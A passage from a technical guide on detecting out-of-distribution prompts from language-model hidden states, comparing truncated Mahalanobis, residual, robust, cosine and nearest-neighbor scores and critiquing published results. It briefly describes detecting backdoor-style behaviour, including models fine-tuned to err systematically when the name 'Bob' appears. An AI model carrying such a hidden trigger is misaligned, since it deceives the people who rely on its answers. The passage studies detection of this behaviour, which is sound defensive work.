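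Rounding errors can still make the score inaccurate if α is tiny. The null-space term is the difference between two similar numbers, divided by αλ̄, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁴ in the difference adds 0.001 to the score when αλ̄ = 0.1 but 100 when αλ̄ = 10⁻⁶. Computing G and the differences in 64-bit precision avoids this problem at the usual values of α.

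## Keeping some principal components and whitening them

Truncation keeps only the k principal components with the most variance and gives the rest a weight of zero, whereas shrinkage keeps every direction of the hidden state and limits the weights on those with little variance. With truncation, the developer estimates k variances instead of d, but the detector misses any prompt that is unusual only in the dropped directions.

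### The procedure

1. Subtract the reference mean μ̂ from each of the n hidden states and stack the deviations as the rows of a matrix X.

2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components vᵢ, and the variance along vᵢ is λᵢ = Dᵢ²/(n − 1), where Dᵢ is the i-th singular value.

3. Keep the k components with the largest variances.

4. For a new prompt h, project the deviation onto each kept component and divide by the standard deviation: zᵢ = vᵢᵀ(h − μ̂)/√λᵢ.

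5. Add up the squares: M_k(h) = z₁² + … + z_k².

Let V_k be the matrix of kept components and Λ_k the diagonal matrix of their variances. Substituting step 4 into step 5 gives

M_k(h) = (h − μ̂)ᵀ V_k Λ_k⁻¹ V_kᵀ (h − μ̂).

Keeping k principal components and whitening them gives the Mahalanobis score with the truncated inverse V_kΛ_k⁻¹V_kᵀ in place of Σ⁻¹. Keeping every component with positive variance gives the pseudo-inverse score, with all its problems, so truncation helps only if k is well below n.

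When k is small, sampling error depends on k/n instead of d/n. If the k directions were fixed in advance, estimating their covariance would preserve about √(1 − k/n) of the separation between familiar and OOD prompts, or 95% for k = 100 and n = 1,000. Components estimated from the data preserve somewhat less of it, because their directions also contain errors. At k = 100 and d = 4,096, the detector stores 3.3 MB per layer and needs about 0.4 million multiplications per score.

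### What whitening changes

Steps 1 to 4 are a whitening transform. Over the reference set, each coordinate zᵢ has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. The truncated Mahalanobis score is the squared length of z, so it equals the squared Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening. Some software whitens with Σ^(−1/2) instead, which adds a rotation but doesn't change lengths or angles.

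Whitening changes cosine similarity and nearest-neighbor distance, and errors in the estimated variances affect both. If two prompts have projections aᵢ and bᵢ onto component i, whose estimated variance is λᵢ, their inner product after whitening is Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ/λᵢ. Underestimating a variance therefore inflates that component's contribution to every inner product and squared distance.

In the extreme case, keeping all n − 1 components when n is at most d puts all reference prompts at equal distances from one another, as in Pires and Branco's result. With 200 prompts, every pair has a squared distance of 398 and a cosine similarity of −0.005, so no reference prompt has a meaningful nearest neighbor in the set. A developer who whitens before using a neighbor or cosine score still has to choose k carefully.

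### The argument for dropping small components

Whether a component is worth keeping depends on how far OOD prompts move along it. Suppose again that OOD prompts have the same covariance as familiar ones, with a squared mean shift of tᵢ along component i. Scoring k components then separates the groups by

Σᵢ (tᵢ/λᵢ) / √(2k)

standard deviations of the familiar scores. Each extra component adds its own shift to the numerator and its random variation to the denominator. For large k, a component improves the separation only if its tᵢ/λᵢ is more than about half the average over the components already kept. The variance matters only through this ratio, so dropping small components is right only if OOD prompts shift little along them, measured in standard deviations.

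Ren and colleagues found this pattern in the image experiment that motivated the relative Mahalanobis score. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the OOD images from CIFAR-10. OOD images had clearly larger average terms than familiar ones along the 120 components with the most variance, and about the same average terms along the rest. The full score had an AUROC of 0.750. Keeping only the top k components raised it to a peak of 0.797 at k = 76, and the relative score reached 0.811. The 0.797 is a best case for truncation, because k was chosen by trying every value on the test data.

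The dilution is easy to calculate for a simulation in the same paper. Two familiar classes in 1,024 dimensions have means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate, and OOD points have means of −3 and +3. The other coordinates have the same distribution for familiar and OOD points, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class. An OOD point therefore lies about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first coordinate, which adds about 64 to its score. But familiar scores average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the shift is only 1.4 standard deviations. The formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.831.

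Truncation by variance could not have fixed this example if it used the shared class covariance, because every coordinate has the same variance within a class. The relative score separated the groups perfectly because it selects directions in another way. Suppose that along some direction the familiar variance is λ and the background variance is λ₀. Subtracting the background score leaves a weight of

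1/λ − 1/λ₀ = (1/λ)(1 − λ/λ₀).

In the simulation, the first coordinate's background variance is 17 times its within-class variance, so it keeps 94% of its weight. Each of the other coordinates has the same variance in both fits and keeps none of its weight. For a language model with one mean and a broad background corpus, the relative score would likewise emphasize directions in which familiar prompts vary much less than general text.

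Ren and colleagues also tested BERT, a text encoder, on CLINC, a benchmark of chatbot intents. Before fine-tuning, the relative score raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the familiar intents, the plain score reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976. They suggest that fine-tuning removes the uninformative features. A developer who uses a general chat model without further training is closer to the case before fine-tuning. Such a developer also usually lacks the class labels needed to compute a mean for each class. With a single mean, the score had an AUROC of only 0.529 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The count of 120 informative components may therefore not hold for a single-mean detector.

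More recently, *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) tested truncation of the shared class covariance on three pretrained image encoders with 512 to 768 dimensions, without fine-tuning. Its rule keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance. The threshold drops to 95% if the spectrum falls slowly, meaning that the component at the 95% point still has more than 1% of the largest component's variance.

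The truncated score beat both Euclidean distance and the full Mahalanobis score in 22 of 24 comparisons, but most of the gains were small. With ImageNet as the familiar data, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on far OOD images and by 0.02 to 0.03 on near OOD images. With the other three datasets, it changed by −0.003 to +0.010. ImageNet has over a million training images, far more than are needed to estimate a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions, so the gains there probably come from removing uninformative directions rather than from reducing sampling error. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not compare truncation with shrinkage or the relative score, either of which might have done as well.

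### The argument for scoring what is left over

The dropped part of a prompt's deviation is the residual

r = (h − μ̂) − V_kV_kᵀ(h − μ̂).

A reference set of English support questions has almost no variance in the directions that encode the language of a prompt. The hidden state of a Swahili prompt could be far from the reference mean in those directions and still have an ordinary truncated score, but its squared residual length ‖r‖² would be large.

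In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the argument for using residuals in image classifiers. They cite earlier findings that OOD features have more of their squared length in the residual space, and evidence that the features of familiar and OOD images become closer to perpendicular as a classifier's classes tighten. They write each competing score as a distance √((h − μ)ᵀA(h − μ)), so the scores differ only in the matrix A. The Mahalanobis score uses Σ⁻¹, while a residual score uses a projection onto the dropped components.

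Guo and colleagues' own detector changes the covariance for every input. It takes the part of the input in the residual space, subtracts the outer product of that part with itself from the class covariance, and inverts the result. This is meant to make the score more sensitive in the residual directions. But working out the inverse shows that if the residual part is many standard deviations long, as they argue it is, its contribution to the score stops growing with its length and depends on its angle to the class mean's residual. They report better results than earlier detectors in most of their image tests, but this isn't evidence that residual length alone is a good score.

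### Tests of both arguments

Janiak and colleagues tested the two positions on pretrained vision models, with ImageNet as the familiar data. They recomputed the error rate using only the first K components, then using only the last K. Some models came close to their best result with a few top components, while others needed most of the spectrum. ViT In21k, an image transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best mainly with the low-variance components, so a fixed rule to drop small components would have removed the most useful part of its features.

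With the relative score, ViT In21k's false positive rate at 95% true positives, averaged over five OOD datasets, also fell from 53.2% to 39.8%. The relative score therefore seems to do more than cancel small components. It can also reduce the weight of a large component if familiar images vary as much within a class as they do overall.

Large average differences along individual components did not guarantee good detection. One version of the model BEiTv2 had larger differences than another along many components but was no better at detecting OOD images. The average term along a component doesn't measure how much the total score varies across familiar images, and correlated terms can make that variation large.

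Janiak and colleagues also ran ViM, a detector that combines the length of the residual with a classifier's outputs. The table gives false positive rates averaged over 21 models, where lower is better. NINCO, a near-OOD set, is one of the five sets in the overall average.

| Score | All five OOD sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3% | 42.8% |
| ViM | 37.7% | 51.5% |

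ViM did best overall but worst on NINCO. A near OOD image shares most of its features with familiar ones, so its residual may be small. However, ViM also uses the classifier's outputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the residual.

ViM was weaker on text in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors for systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. The detectors used 768-dimensional embeddings from a text encoder. On the four ordinary test sets, ViM classified 81% to 94% of queries correctly. The full Mahalanobis score did better on three of them, with 92% to 99%, and slightly worse on the fourth, with 80.0% against ViM's 80.8%.

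The ablation covers only vision models, so a developer can't infer from it which components matter in a language model. It does show that neither position holds for every model. A developer can avoid choosing between the two positions by keeping the top components and scoring the residual separately.

### An example with five components

Let a reference set have variances of 16, 9, 4, 0.04 and 0.01 along its five principal components. The first three account for 99.8% of the total variance, so a 99% rule keeps k = 3. Take a familiar point and two OOD points, with these deviations from the mean:

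- Familiar: (4, 3, 2, 0.2, 0.1), one standard deviation along every component.
- A: (16, 9, 2, 0.2, 0.1), far out along the first two components.
- B: (4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5), five standard deviations out along each of the last two.

The combined score is

M_comb(h) = M_k(h) + ‖r‖²/σ²,

where σ² is the average variance of the dropped components, here (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. The last row gives the value that only 1% of familiar points would exceed if the data were Gaussian.

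| Point | Top three components | Squared residual | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| A | 26 | 0.05 | 28 |
| B | 3 | 1.25 | 53 |
| 1% cutoff | 11.3 | 0.28 | about 16 |

The top components detect only A, the residual detects only B, and the combined score detects both. Euclidean distance would miss B, because B's squared distance from the mean is 30.25, only slightly more than the familiar point's 29.05.

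With exact variances, the full Mahalanobis score would also detect both points. The combined score is less sensitive to errors in the small variances because it replaces them with their average. If we estimated the smallest variance as 0.001 from the reference set instead of 0.01, the familiar point's full score would rise from 5 to 14, while its combined score would rise only to 5.4. Shrinkage has a similar effect without a sharp boundary between kept and dropped components.

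At realistic sizes, σ² needs to be estimated from held-out familiar prompts. The components are fitted to the reference prompts, so the residuals of those prompts are too short.

Second, variation in the residual term can hide a change in the top components' score. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, the residual term sums over 3,996 directions. Even if all of them had the same variance, the residual term would have a standard deviation of about 89, compared with 14 for the top components. An OOD prompt that adds 60 to the top score would raise that score by 4.2 standard deviations but the sum by only 0.7. The developer can avoid this by standardizing each part on held-out familiar prompts before adding them, or by giving each part its own threshold.

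### Choosing the number of components

The rules for k differ in whether they need examples of OOD prompts:

| Rule | Components it keeps | Needs OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Enough to reach a set share of the total variance | No |
| Marchenko–Pastur cutoff | Those with more variance than sampling noise would produce | No |
| Held-out likelihood | The k whose combined model best predicts held-out familiar prompts | No |
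| Separation | Those along which familiar and OOD prompts differ most | Yes |

Explained variance is the simplest rule, but extreme dimensions can make it useless. In the LLaMA2-7B example, both extreme dimensions take their large values at the same token, so one component accounts for about 99% of the total variance. A 95% rule would keep only that component. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's adjustment wouldn't help, because the component that reaches 95% would also be the largest one, and their rule would stay at 95%. The developer should therefore remove the extreme dimensions before applying either rule.

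The Marchenko–Pastur cutoff asks which components stand out from sampling noise. Suppose that all but a few directions have the same true variance σ². The cutoff is then the upper end of the Marchenko–Pastur interval,

σ²(1 + √(d/n))²,

and the rule keeps the components above this value. At d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, it is 9.1σ².

A component that passes the cutoff can still be inaccurate. In the same model with 1,000 prompts, a direction with a true variance of 10σ² has an estimated variance of about 14.6σ². The estimated component is also tilted, with only 65% of its squared length along the true direction. The real variance of familiar prompts along the estimated component is about 6.9σ², less than half the estimate, so the detector gives that component too little weight.

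Hidden states also fit the equal-noise assumption poorly, because their variances usually decline gradually with no clear break between signal and noise. The developer can instead shuffle each coordinate independently across the prompts, which destroys the correlations but keeps each coordinate's variance, and then keep the components whose variances exceed those of the shuffled data. Both methods find directions that the sample can estimate, but OOD prompts may differ in other directions.

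Held-out likelihood works as it did for shrinkage, except that the developer searches over k instead of α and gives all the dropped components the same variance, σ². It has the same limitation as the other rules that use only familiar prompts.

Selection by separation uses OOD prompts to find the useful directions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed 200 principal components of the document embeddings and projected familiar and OOD queries onto them. They ranked the components with a t-test, which measures whether the two groups have different averages, and compared this ranking with the usual one by variance. The detector in the table below counts training queries within a fixed radius of the new query and takes a majority vote. It treats a query with no neighbors as OOD. The numbers are shares of queries classified correctly:

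| Test set | Ranked by variance | Ranked by t-test |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 questions | 0.942 | 0.985 |
| Substance use questions | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| StackExchange | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| MS MARCO | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| COVID-19, generated attacks | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| COVID-19, posts from the forum 4chan | 0.682 | 0.761 |
| Substance use, generated attacks | 0.729 | 0.870 |

The t-test ranking helped most on two of the three attack sets and on the COVID-19 questions, and it did worse on MS MARCO. On average, the detector used 13 components with the t-test and 7 with the variance ranking, so the two versions differed in size as well as ranking. Both versions used labeled queries to tune the number of components and the radius, so even the variance ranking relied on OOD examples here.

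For COVID-19, the components that the t-test favored included the 97th and 180th largest by variance, well beyond what a strict variance rule might keep. This is some evidence from text data that low-variance components can carry a useful signal.

A t-test compares only means, so it can miss components that matter for a squared distance. If half the OOD prompts lie five standard deviations above the familiar mean on some component and half lie five below, their mean equals the familiar mean. The t-test would rank that component last, although a Mahalanobis score would detect every one of those prompts. Comparing average squared deviations instead would identify the component. Selecting components with OOD prompts also favors the kind of prompt used, so the developer needs to test the detector on other kinds.

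### Robust density estimation

Ordinary principal components are straight directions, and a few strange reference prompts can change them. Robust density estimation addresses both problems by combining kernel principal component analysis with the minimum covariance determinant:

1. Compute a similarity between every pair of reference prompts, commonly exp(−γ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Center the resulting n by n matrix and take its top k eigenvectors. These give each prompt k new coordinates, which can follow curved patterns in the hidden states.

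2. Search for the subset of reference prompts, at least about half of them, whose covariance in these coordinates has the smallest determinant. This is the most compact subset of that size. Use its mean and covariance, so that outliers in the reference set have little influence.

3. Score a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance in the k coordinates.

The second step fits a covariance to only a subset of the prompts, so it needs enough of them. If the subset has k prompts or fewer, its covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the search is meaningless. A common guideline is at least five prompts per dimension, which means 500 prompts for k = 100, or at most 40 components for 200 prompts. A detector that fits each class separately needs this many prompts in every class. Applied directly to 4,096 dimensions, the guideline would require more than 20,000 prompts.

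The kernel can also make the score miss very unfamiliar prompts. If a prompt is far from every reference prompt, all its similarities are close to zero, and moving it farther away no longer changes its coordinates. When the reference prompts are all about equally similar to the rest of the set, those coordinates lie near the center, so the prompt looks typical. The developer should check the score on obviously strange text and, if necessary, add the length of the residual in the kernel's feature space.

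Robust estimation can also leave out acceptable prompts. If 10% of them are in Spanish and form a separate group, the search for a compact subset may exclude that group, and the detector will then flag Spanish prompts. The method is most useful when the reference set may contain prompts that don't belong there. Vazhentsev and colleagues' results on averaged vectors showed that it isn't a general remedy for weak hidden-state features.

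### Scoring a summary of each layer

Another way to reduce the dimension is to compute one number per layer and fit the covariance to those numbers. Min and colleagues' backdoor detector uses distances. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used the outputs of probes, in this case linear classifiers trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is true. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then combined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from easy questions without "Bob". For Llama 2 7B, the vector has 32 numbers, while a hidden state has 4,096.

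The Mahalanobis distance of this vector distinguished hard questions with Bob from hard questions without Bob with an AUROC of 0.95, even though the reference set contained only easy questions. But the vector contains only the outputs of probes trained to track truth. A prompt on an unfamiliar topic may leave those outputs unchanged, and then no estimate of their covariance would help to detect it.

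## Replacing the covariance with cosine or nearest-neighbor scores

A developer with too few prompts to estimate a covariance can use cosine or nearest-neighbor scores, which compare a new hidden state h with the reference mean or with the hidden states of individual reference prompts. These scores don't require inverting a matrix, so they can be computed even when there are far fewer prompts than dimensions.

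The common versions are:

- **Cosine distance to a mean**, 1 − cos(h, μ), where cos(h, μ) = hᵀμ/(‖h‖‖μ‖). It depends only on the angle between h and μ.
- **Cosine distance to the closest reference prompt**, 1 − maxⱼ cos(h, hⱼ).
- **Distance to the k-th neighbor**, the k-th smallest Euclidean distance from h to a reference prompt. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scales all vectors to unit length before measuring it. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a variant that averages the distances to the k nearest prompts.

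### The covariance these scores assume

For two vectors u and v of unit length,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2uᵀv = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

When two vectors are scaled to unit length, their cosine distance is half their squared Euclidean distance. Squared Euclidean distance is a Mahalanobis score whose covariance is the identity matrix, so these scores use the identity instead of an estimated covariance. This removes the sampling error in the covariance, but the scores no longer account for how familiar prompts vary a lot in some directions and very little in others.

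A small example shows what this can cost. Suppose familiar hidden states have three uncorrelated coordinates with mean (40, 2, 2) and standard deviations 30, 1 and 1. Take three new prompts:

| Prompt | Position relative to familiar prompts | Mahalanobis score | Cosine distance to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 2, 2) | one standard deviation out in the first coordinate | 1 | 0.021 |
| B = (40, 8, 2) | six standard deviations out in the second | 36 | 0.011 |
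| C = (−20, 2, 2) | two standard deviations out in the first | 4 | 1.98 |

Only B is clearly unusual, but it has the smallest cosine distance. The first coordinate is so much larger than the others that it almost completely determines the angle. C's distance is close to the maximum of 2 because its first coordinate has changed sign, which is ordinary for a coordinate with this mean and standard deviation.

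Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation puts A and B in the right order, with distances of 0.052 and 0.166. But C still has the largest distance, 0.217, because an angle also depends on where the origin lies. Whitening the hidden states before taking the cosine has the same limitation and again requires estimating variances.

The extreme dimensions of real models also have this effect. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the average over a 50-token prompt has values of about 51 and −30 in the two extreme dimensions. If tokens of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 in the other dimensions, these two values account for more than 90% of the average's squared length. Two prompts with similar numbers of tokens would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more, regardless of topic. A developer should remove these dimensions before using a cosine score, as they should before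 shrinking the covariance toward λ̄I.

Cosine scores also discard the length of the hidden state. This can help, since Müller and Hein found that variation in length made the Mahalanobis score less reliable on image models. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. They choose β from the geometry of the familiar data. This typically did better than a fixed scaling, so unit length isn't necessarily the best choice, even for vision models.

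### Cosine against Mahalanobis on LLaMA

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison on large language models in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. They represented each prompt by its last token's hidden state in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For far OOD detection, the familiar prompts were film reviews from SST-2 or newsgroup posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the OOD prompts came from other datasets. For near OOD detection, they treated half of the banking or travel intents in the chatbot benchmark CLINC150 as familiar and the rest as OOD.

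Without fine-tuning, both scores had AUROCs of 0.990 or more on every far OOD test. The near OOD tests were harder:

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

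Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance outperforms the other detectors, but these results don't support that for models without fine-tuning. Across 16 comparisons, including the far OOD tests, the Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC in 10 and cosine in 5, with one tie. Some of these small differences in AUROC accompany large differences in errors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar travel prompts, cosine accepted 73% of OOD prompts on the 13B model, against 49% for Mahalanobis. On the 65B model, cosine accepted 8% and Mahalanobis 18%.

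In both domains, Mahalanobis does better on the two smaller models and cosine does better on the two larger ones. The hidden state grows from 4,096 dimensions in the 7B model to 8,192 in the 65B model while the reference set stays the same size, so a worsening covariance estimate could explain the change. But the models differ in many other ways, and most of the gaps between the two scores are too small to be strong evidence.

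The case for cosine is stronger after fine-tuning on few examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to generate the class label, using one, five or ten examples per class or the full training set. They cut the validation set, which the scores use as their reference set, to the same number of examples. With one example per class, cosine had AUROCs of 0.905 to 0.991 on the four datasets, while the Mahalanobis score was at chance, 0.5. On the banking intents, cosine reached 0.962 and Mahalanobis 0.863 with five examples per class, but the two were nearly equal with the full training set, at 0.964 and 0.958.

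### Why one example per class gives exactly chance

With one prompt per class, each reference prompt is its own class mean, so every deviation is zero and the shared covariance is a matrix of zeros. This agrees with the rank limit of n − C, which is 0 here.

A matrix of zeros has no inverse, and its pseudo-inverse is also all zeros. Every new prompt therefore scores zero, so familiar and OOD prompts tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 when ties count as half. This matches the reported result.

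A ridge would have given a very different result. With ε added to the diagonal, the score becomes

min over c of ‖h − μ_c‖²/ε,

the squared Euclidean distance to the closest reference prompt, multiplied by a constant. That is a nearest-neighbor score, and it would probably have performed much more like cosine. The largest gap between the two methods therefore seems to come from how the software handled a zero matrix.

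Liu and colleagues cite earlier papers for the details of the cosine and Mahalanobis scores. Zhou and colleagues, whom they cite for the cosine score, define it by the highest similarity to any validation example, and use a pseudo-inverse for Mahalanobis. Scikit-learn's *EmpiricalCovariance* class also stores a pseudo-inverse as its precision matrix by default. If Liu and colleagues followed these definitions, as the 0.5 suggests, their cosine score is a nearest-neighbor score with k = 1.

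The "full" rows don't test a well-estimated covariance either. In the splits used by Zhou and colleagues, the validation sets have 872 prompts for SST-2 and 1,876 for 20 Newsgroups. The standard CLINC150 validation split has 20 utterances for each of the 15 intents in a domain, so half a domain supplies about 150. All these numbers are far below the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-7B. With seven or eight familiar banking intents, the ranks would be:

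| Examples per class | Reference prompts | Rank of the shared covariance | Mahalanobis, banking | Cosine, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 to 40 | 28 to 32 | 0.863 | 0.962 |
| 20 (full validation set) | 140 to 160 | 133 to 152 | 0.958 | 0.964 |

A pseudo-inverse score based on about 140 of 4,096 directions nearly matched cosine, which is surprisingly good for such a poor covariance estimate. It is unclear whether shrinkage would have beaten cosine. The model with five examples per class also had less fine-tuning data, so the rows differ in more than the covariance.

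Cosine uses unit-length vectors and a fixed covariance, while the standard Mahalanobis score uses unscaled vectors and an estimated covariance. A developer can separate the effects of scaling and covariance by also testing Euclidean distance on unscaled vectors and Mahalanobis distance on unit-length vectors. Müller and Hein's results on image models suggest that scaling alone could explain part of any advantage cosine shows.

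Other models gave similar results. On the full banking data after fine-tuning, cosine beat Mahalanobis by 0.011 on OPT-6.7B and by 0.003 on LLaMA2-7B. Running LLaMA-7B in 8-bit precision on the film reviews lowered both scores from about 0.99, to 0.960 for cosine and 0.955 for Mahalanobis.

### The isotropy explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine to isotropy, where hidden states point in all directions about equally. They measured isotropy by the average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts in the last layer. For LLaMA-7B, this was 0.47 over all of CLINC150, 0.55 for the banking intents and 0.53 for travel. For the text encoder RoBERTa-large, it was about 0.999 on all three.

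LLaMA's hidden states are clearly less concentrated than RoBERTa's, but with an average cosine of 0.47 they are not isotropic. Independent vectors with no preferred direction have an average cosine of 0, and in 4,096 dimensions the cosine of a single pair is rarely more than 0.05 from 0. The average cosine of a large set of unit vectors nearly equals the squared length of their mean, so about 47% of the squared length of the normalized hidden states comes from an offset common to all prompts.

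A cosine score can work even when the average cosine is high. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of 0.998 with the cosine score on 20 Newsgroups, the same as LLaMA-7B. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so similarities of 0.9995 for familiar prompts and 0.9985 for OOD prompts would give a perfect AUROC. On SST-2, RoBERTa's cosine score reached only 0.919, compared with 0.990 for LLaMA's, which fits the isotropy explanation better. But the two models also differ in size, training and architecture.

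A developer also can't tell from the average cosine whether the covariance is close to the identity. Suppose the hidden states have a mean of zero and one component holds 99% of the variance. If half the prompts point each way along that component, the positive and negative similarities cancel and the average cosine is about 0, the same as for perfectly isotropic states. To check the assumption behind cosine scores, a developer should look at the eigenvalue spectrum instead.

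Mahalanobis still outperformed cosine on the encoder. After fine-tuning on the banking intents, RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.821 with Mahalanobis and 0.793 with cosine. This could be because the encoder's variance is more uneven, as the isotropy explanation implies. It could also be because RoBERTa-large has 1,024 dimensions, a quarter as many as LLaMA-7B, so the same reference set determines more of the covariance.

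### Subtracting the mean first

A shared offset makes all cosines similar, and subtracting the mean removes it. To see what the offset does, write two hidden states as m + a and m + b, where m is the offset and a and b are perpendicular to it and much shorter. Then

1 − cos(m + a, m + b) ≈ ‖a − b‖²/(2‖m‖²).

With a large offset, cosine distance is close to Euclidean distance between the remaining parts, divided by a constant, so the ranking can still be useful, as it was for RoBERTa. But the distances are tiny, and low precision can erase the differences between them. Just below 1, float16 has steps of about 0.0005, so many cosines near 0.999 would round to the same value.

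After centering, the cosine compares the directions in which two prompts deviate from the mean and ignores how far they deviate. If a familiar prompt deviates by (1, 0) and a new prompt by (10, 0), their cosine distance is zero. Without centering, a prompt ten times as far from the mean as any familiar one would usually stand out. The developer can recover the size of the deviation by keeping ‖h − μ‖ as a separate score.

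Centering at the reference mean also makes the cosine distance to that mean undefined, because the mean becomes the zero vector. The developer has to either subtract a different center, such as the mean of a broad background set, or compare prompts with class means or nearest neighbors.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) used a centered cosine score to look for questions without a valid answer, in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each answerable question was paired with a similar unanswerable one. For example, "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" was paired with "What is the last Fibonacci number?" There were 50 pairs in mathematics, 10 about facts and 30 about the output of Python expressions.

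The procedure averages the last layer's hidden states over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the mean of all prompts in the run. The score is the cosine distance from the result to the centroid of the answerable prompts of the same kind. There are only 10 to 50 such prompts for thousands of dimensions, so a full covariance would have been almost entirely undetermined.

On the mathematics questions, AUROCs were 0.78 to 0.84 across all three models. Searching the model's answer for words of refusal reached 0.63 to 0.73. Comparing five sampled answers for disagreement did worse, at 0.30 to 0.62, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. On the factual questions, there was no significant difference for any model.

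Du's centering makes the groups look more different than they are. Subtracting the mean of all 60 code prompts, 30 of each kind, makes the two group means exact opposites, a for the answerable prompts and −a for the unanswerable ones. The answerable prompts then tend to be closer to a than the unanswerable ones are, even if the labels are random. For N vectors of equal length with random labels, the expected gap between the groups' average cosine distances to a is about 2/√(N − 1), or 0.26 for 60 prompts.

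Du centers the mathematics and factual prompts together, so each kind keeps a common direction, which reduces the bias. If the answerable prompts have an average similarity of s to their centroid, the expected gap is roughly 2(1 − s²)/((N − 1)s). The ranges in the table cover the three models:

| Kind of question | Pairs | Observed gap | Gap expected from random labels | AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
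| Mathematics | 50 | 0.37 to 0.39 | about 0.05 | 0.78 to 0.84 | below 0.0001 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.06 to 0.10 | about 0.08 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Code | 30 | 0.29 to 0.41 | about 0.26 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.008 to 0.155 |

The mathematics result is far larger than this bias. The factual gap is about what random labels would produce, so AUROCs near 0.7 are not evidence of even a weak signal. The bias could also account for most of the code gap. Du attributes the mixed significance for code to greater variation among the prompts, but the bias explains it at least as well. The AUROCs aren't corrected for the bias, but the p-values are, because Du's test shuffles the labels and recomputes the centroid each time. A developer can avoid the bias by computing the mean and the centroid from prompts that aren't used for testing.

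Du argues that the factual test was large enough because an earlier run with 10 mathematics pairs reached p < 0.01. An equally large factual effect is therefore unlikely, but 10 pairs can't rule out a smaller one.

It is less clear what the mathematics signal represents. In a run with 20 pairs, the gap was largest in layers 2 to 5, at 0.98 to 1.09, and fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 in the last layer. Early layers mostly reflect the words of the prompt, and many of the unanswerable questions contain unusual terms, such as "infinity" or "largest prime". Du acknowledges that unusual wording could explain part of the result. If so, the detector is partly responding to unfamiliar phrasing, which only sometimes coincides with an impossible question.

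### What neighbor scores need instead of a covariance

A nearest-neighbor score makes no assumption about the overall shape of the reference set, so it can flag a prompt in the empty region between two clusters. The score can also be read as an estimate of density. If r_k is the distance from h to its k-th neighbor and p(h) is the density of familiar prompts at h, then

k/n ≈ p(h) · V_d · r_k^d,

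where V_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. A larger r_k means a lower density. The estimated density itself is useless in thousands of dimensions, since at d = 4,096 a 1% change in r_k changes its logarithm by about 41, but the ranking doesn't depend on this.

With a neighbor score, the reference set has to cover everything the developer wants to accept. A Gaussian can give a low score to a new combination of familiar features, but a neighbor score can do so only if an example is nearby. Different wordings of one request may need examples too. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) measured Euclidean distances between last-token hidden states in the middle of Llama-2-13b-chat. Among paraphrases of a query, the one on which the model performed worst tended to lie relatively far from the original. A neighbor score might therefore flag some of the wordings the model handles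 badly, but it would also flag harmless wordings that are equally far away.

The number of neighbors k sets the size of the smallest group that counts as familiar. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reference prompts are in Spanish. With k = 5, a new Spanish prompt's fifth-nearest neighbor is also Spanish, so the prompt can score low. With k = 20, at least half of its neighbors are in other languages, so the detector may flag it. But a small k can also cause errors, because with k = 1 a single unwanted prompt in the reference set makes everything close to it look familiar.

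A developer can use held-out familiar prompts to check whether the detector flags small groups, but not to find the k that best detects OOD prompts. The developer should increase k as the reference set grows, since k = 10 covers 1% of 1,000 prompts but only 0.1% of 10,000. When scoring the reference prompts themselves, the detector has to leave out each prompt's zero distance to itself.

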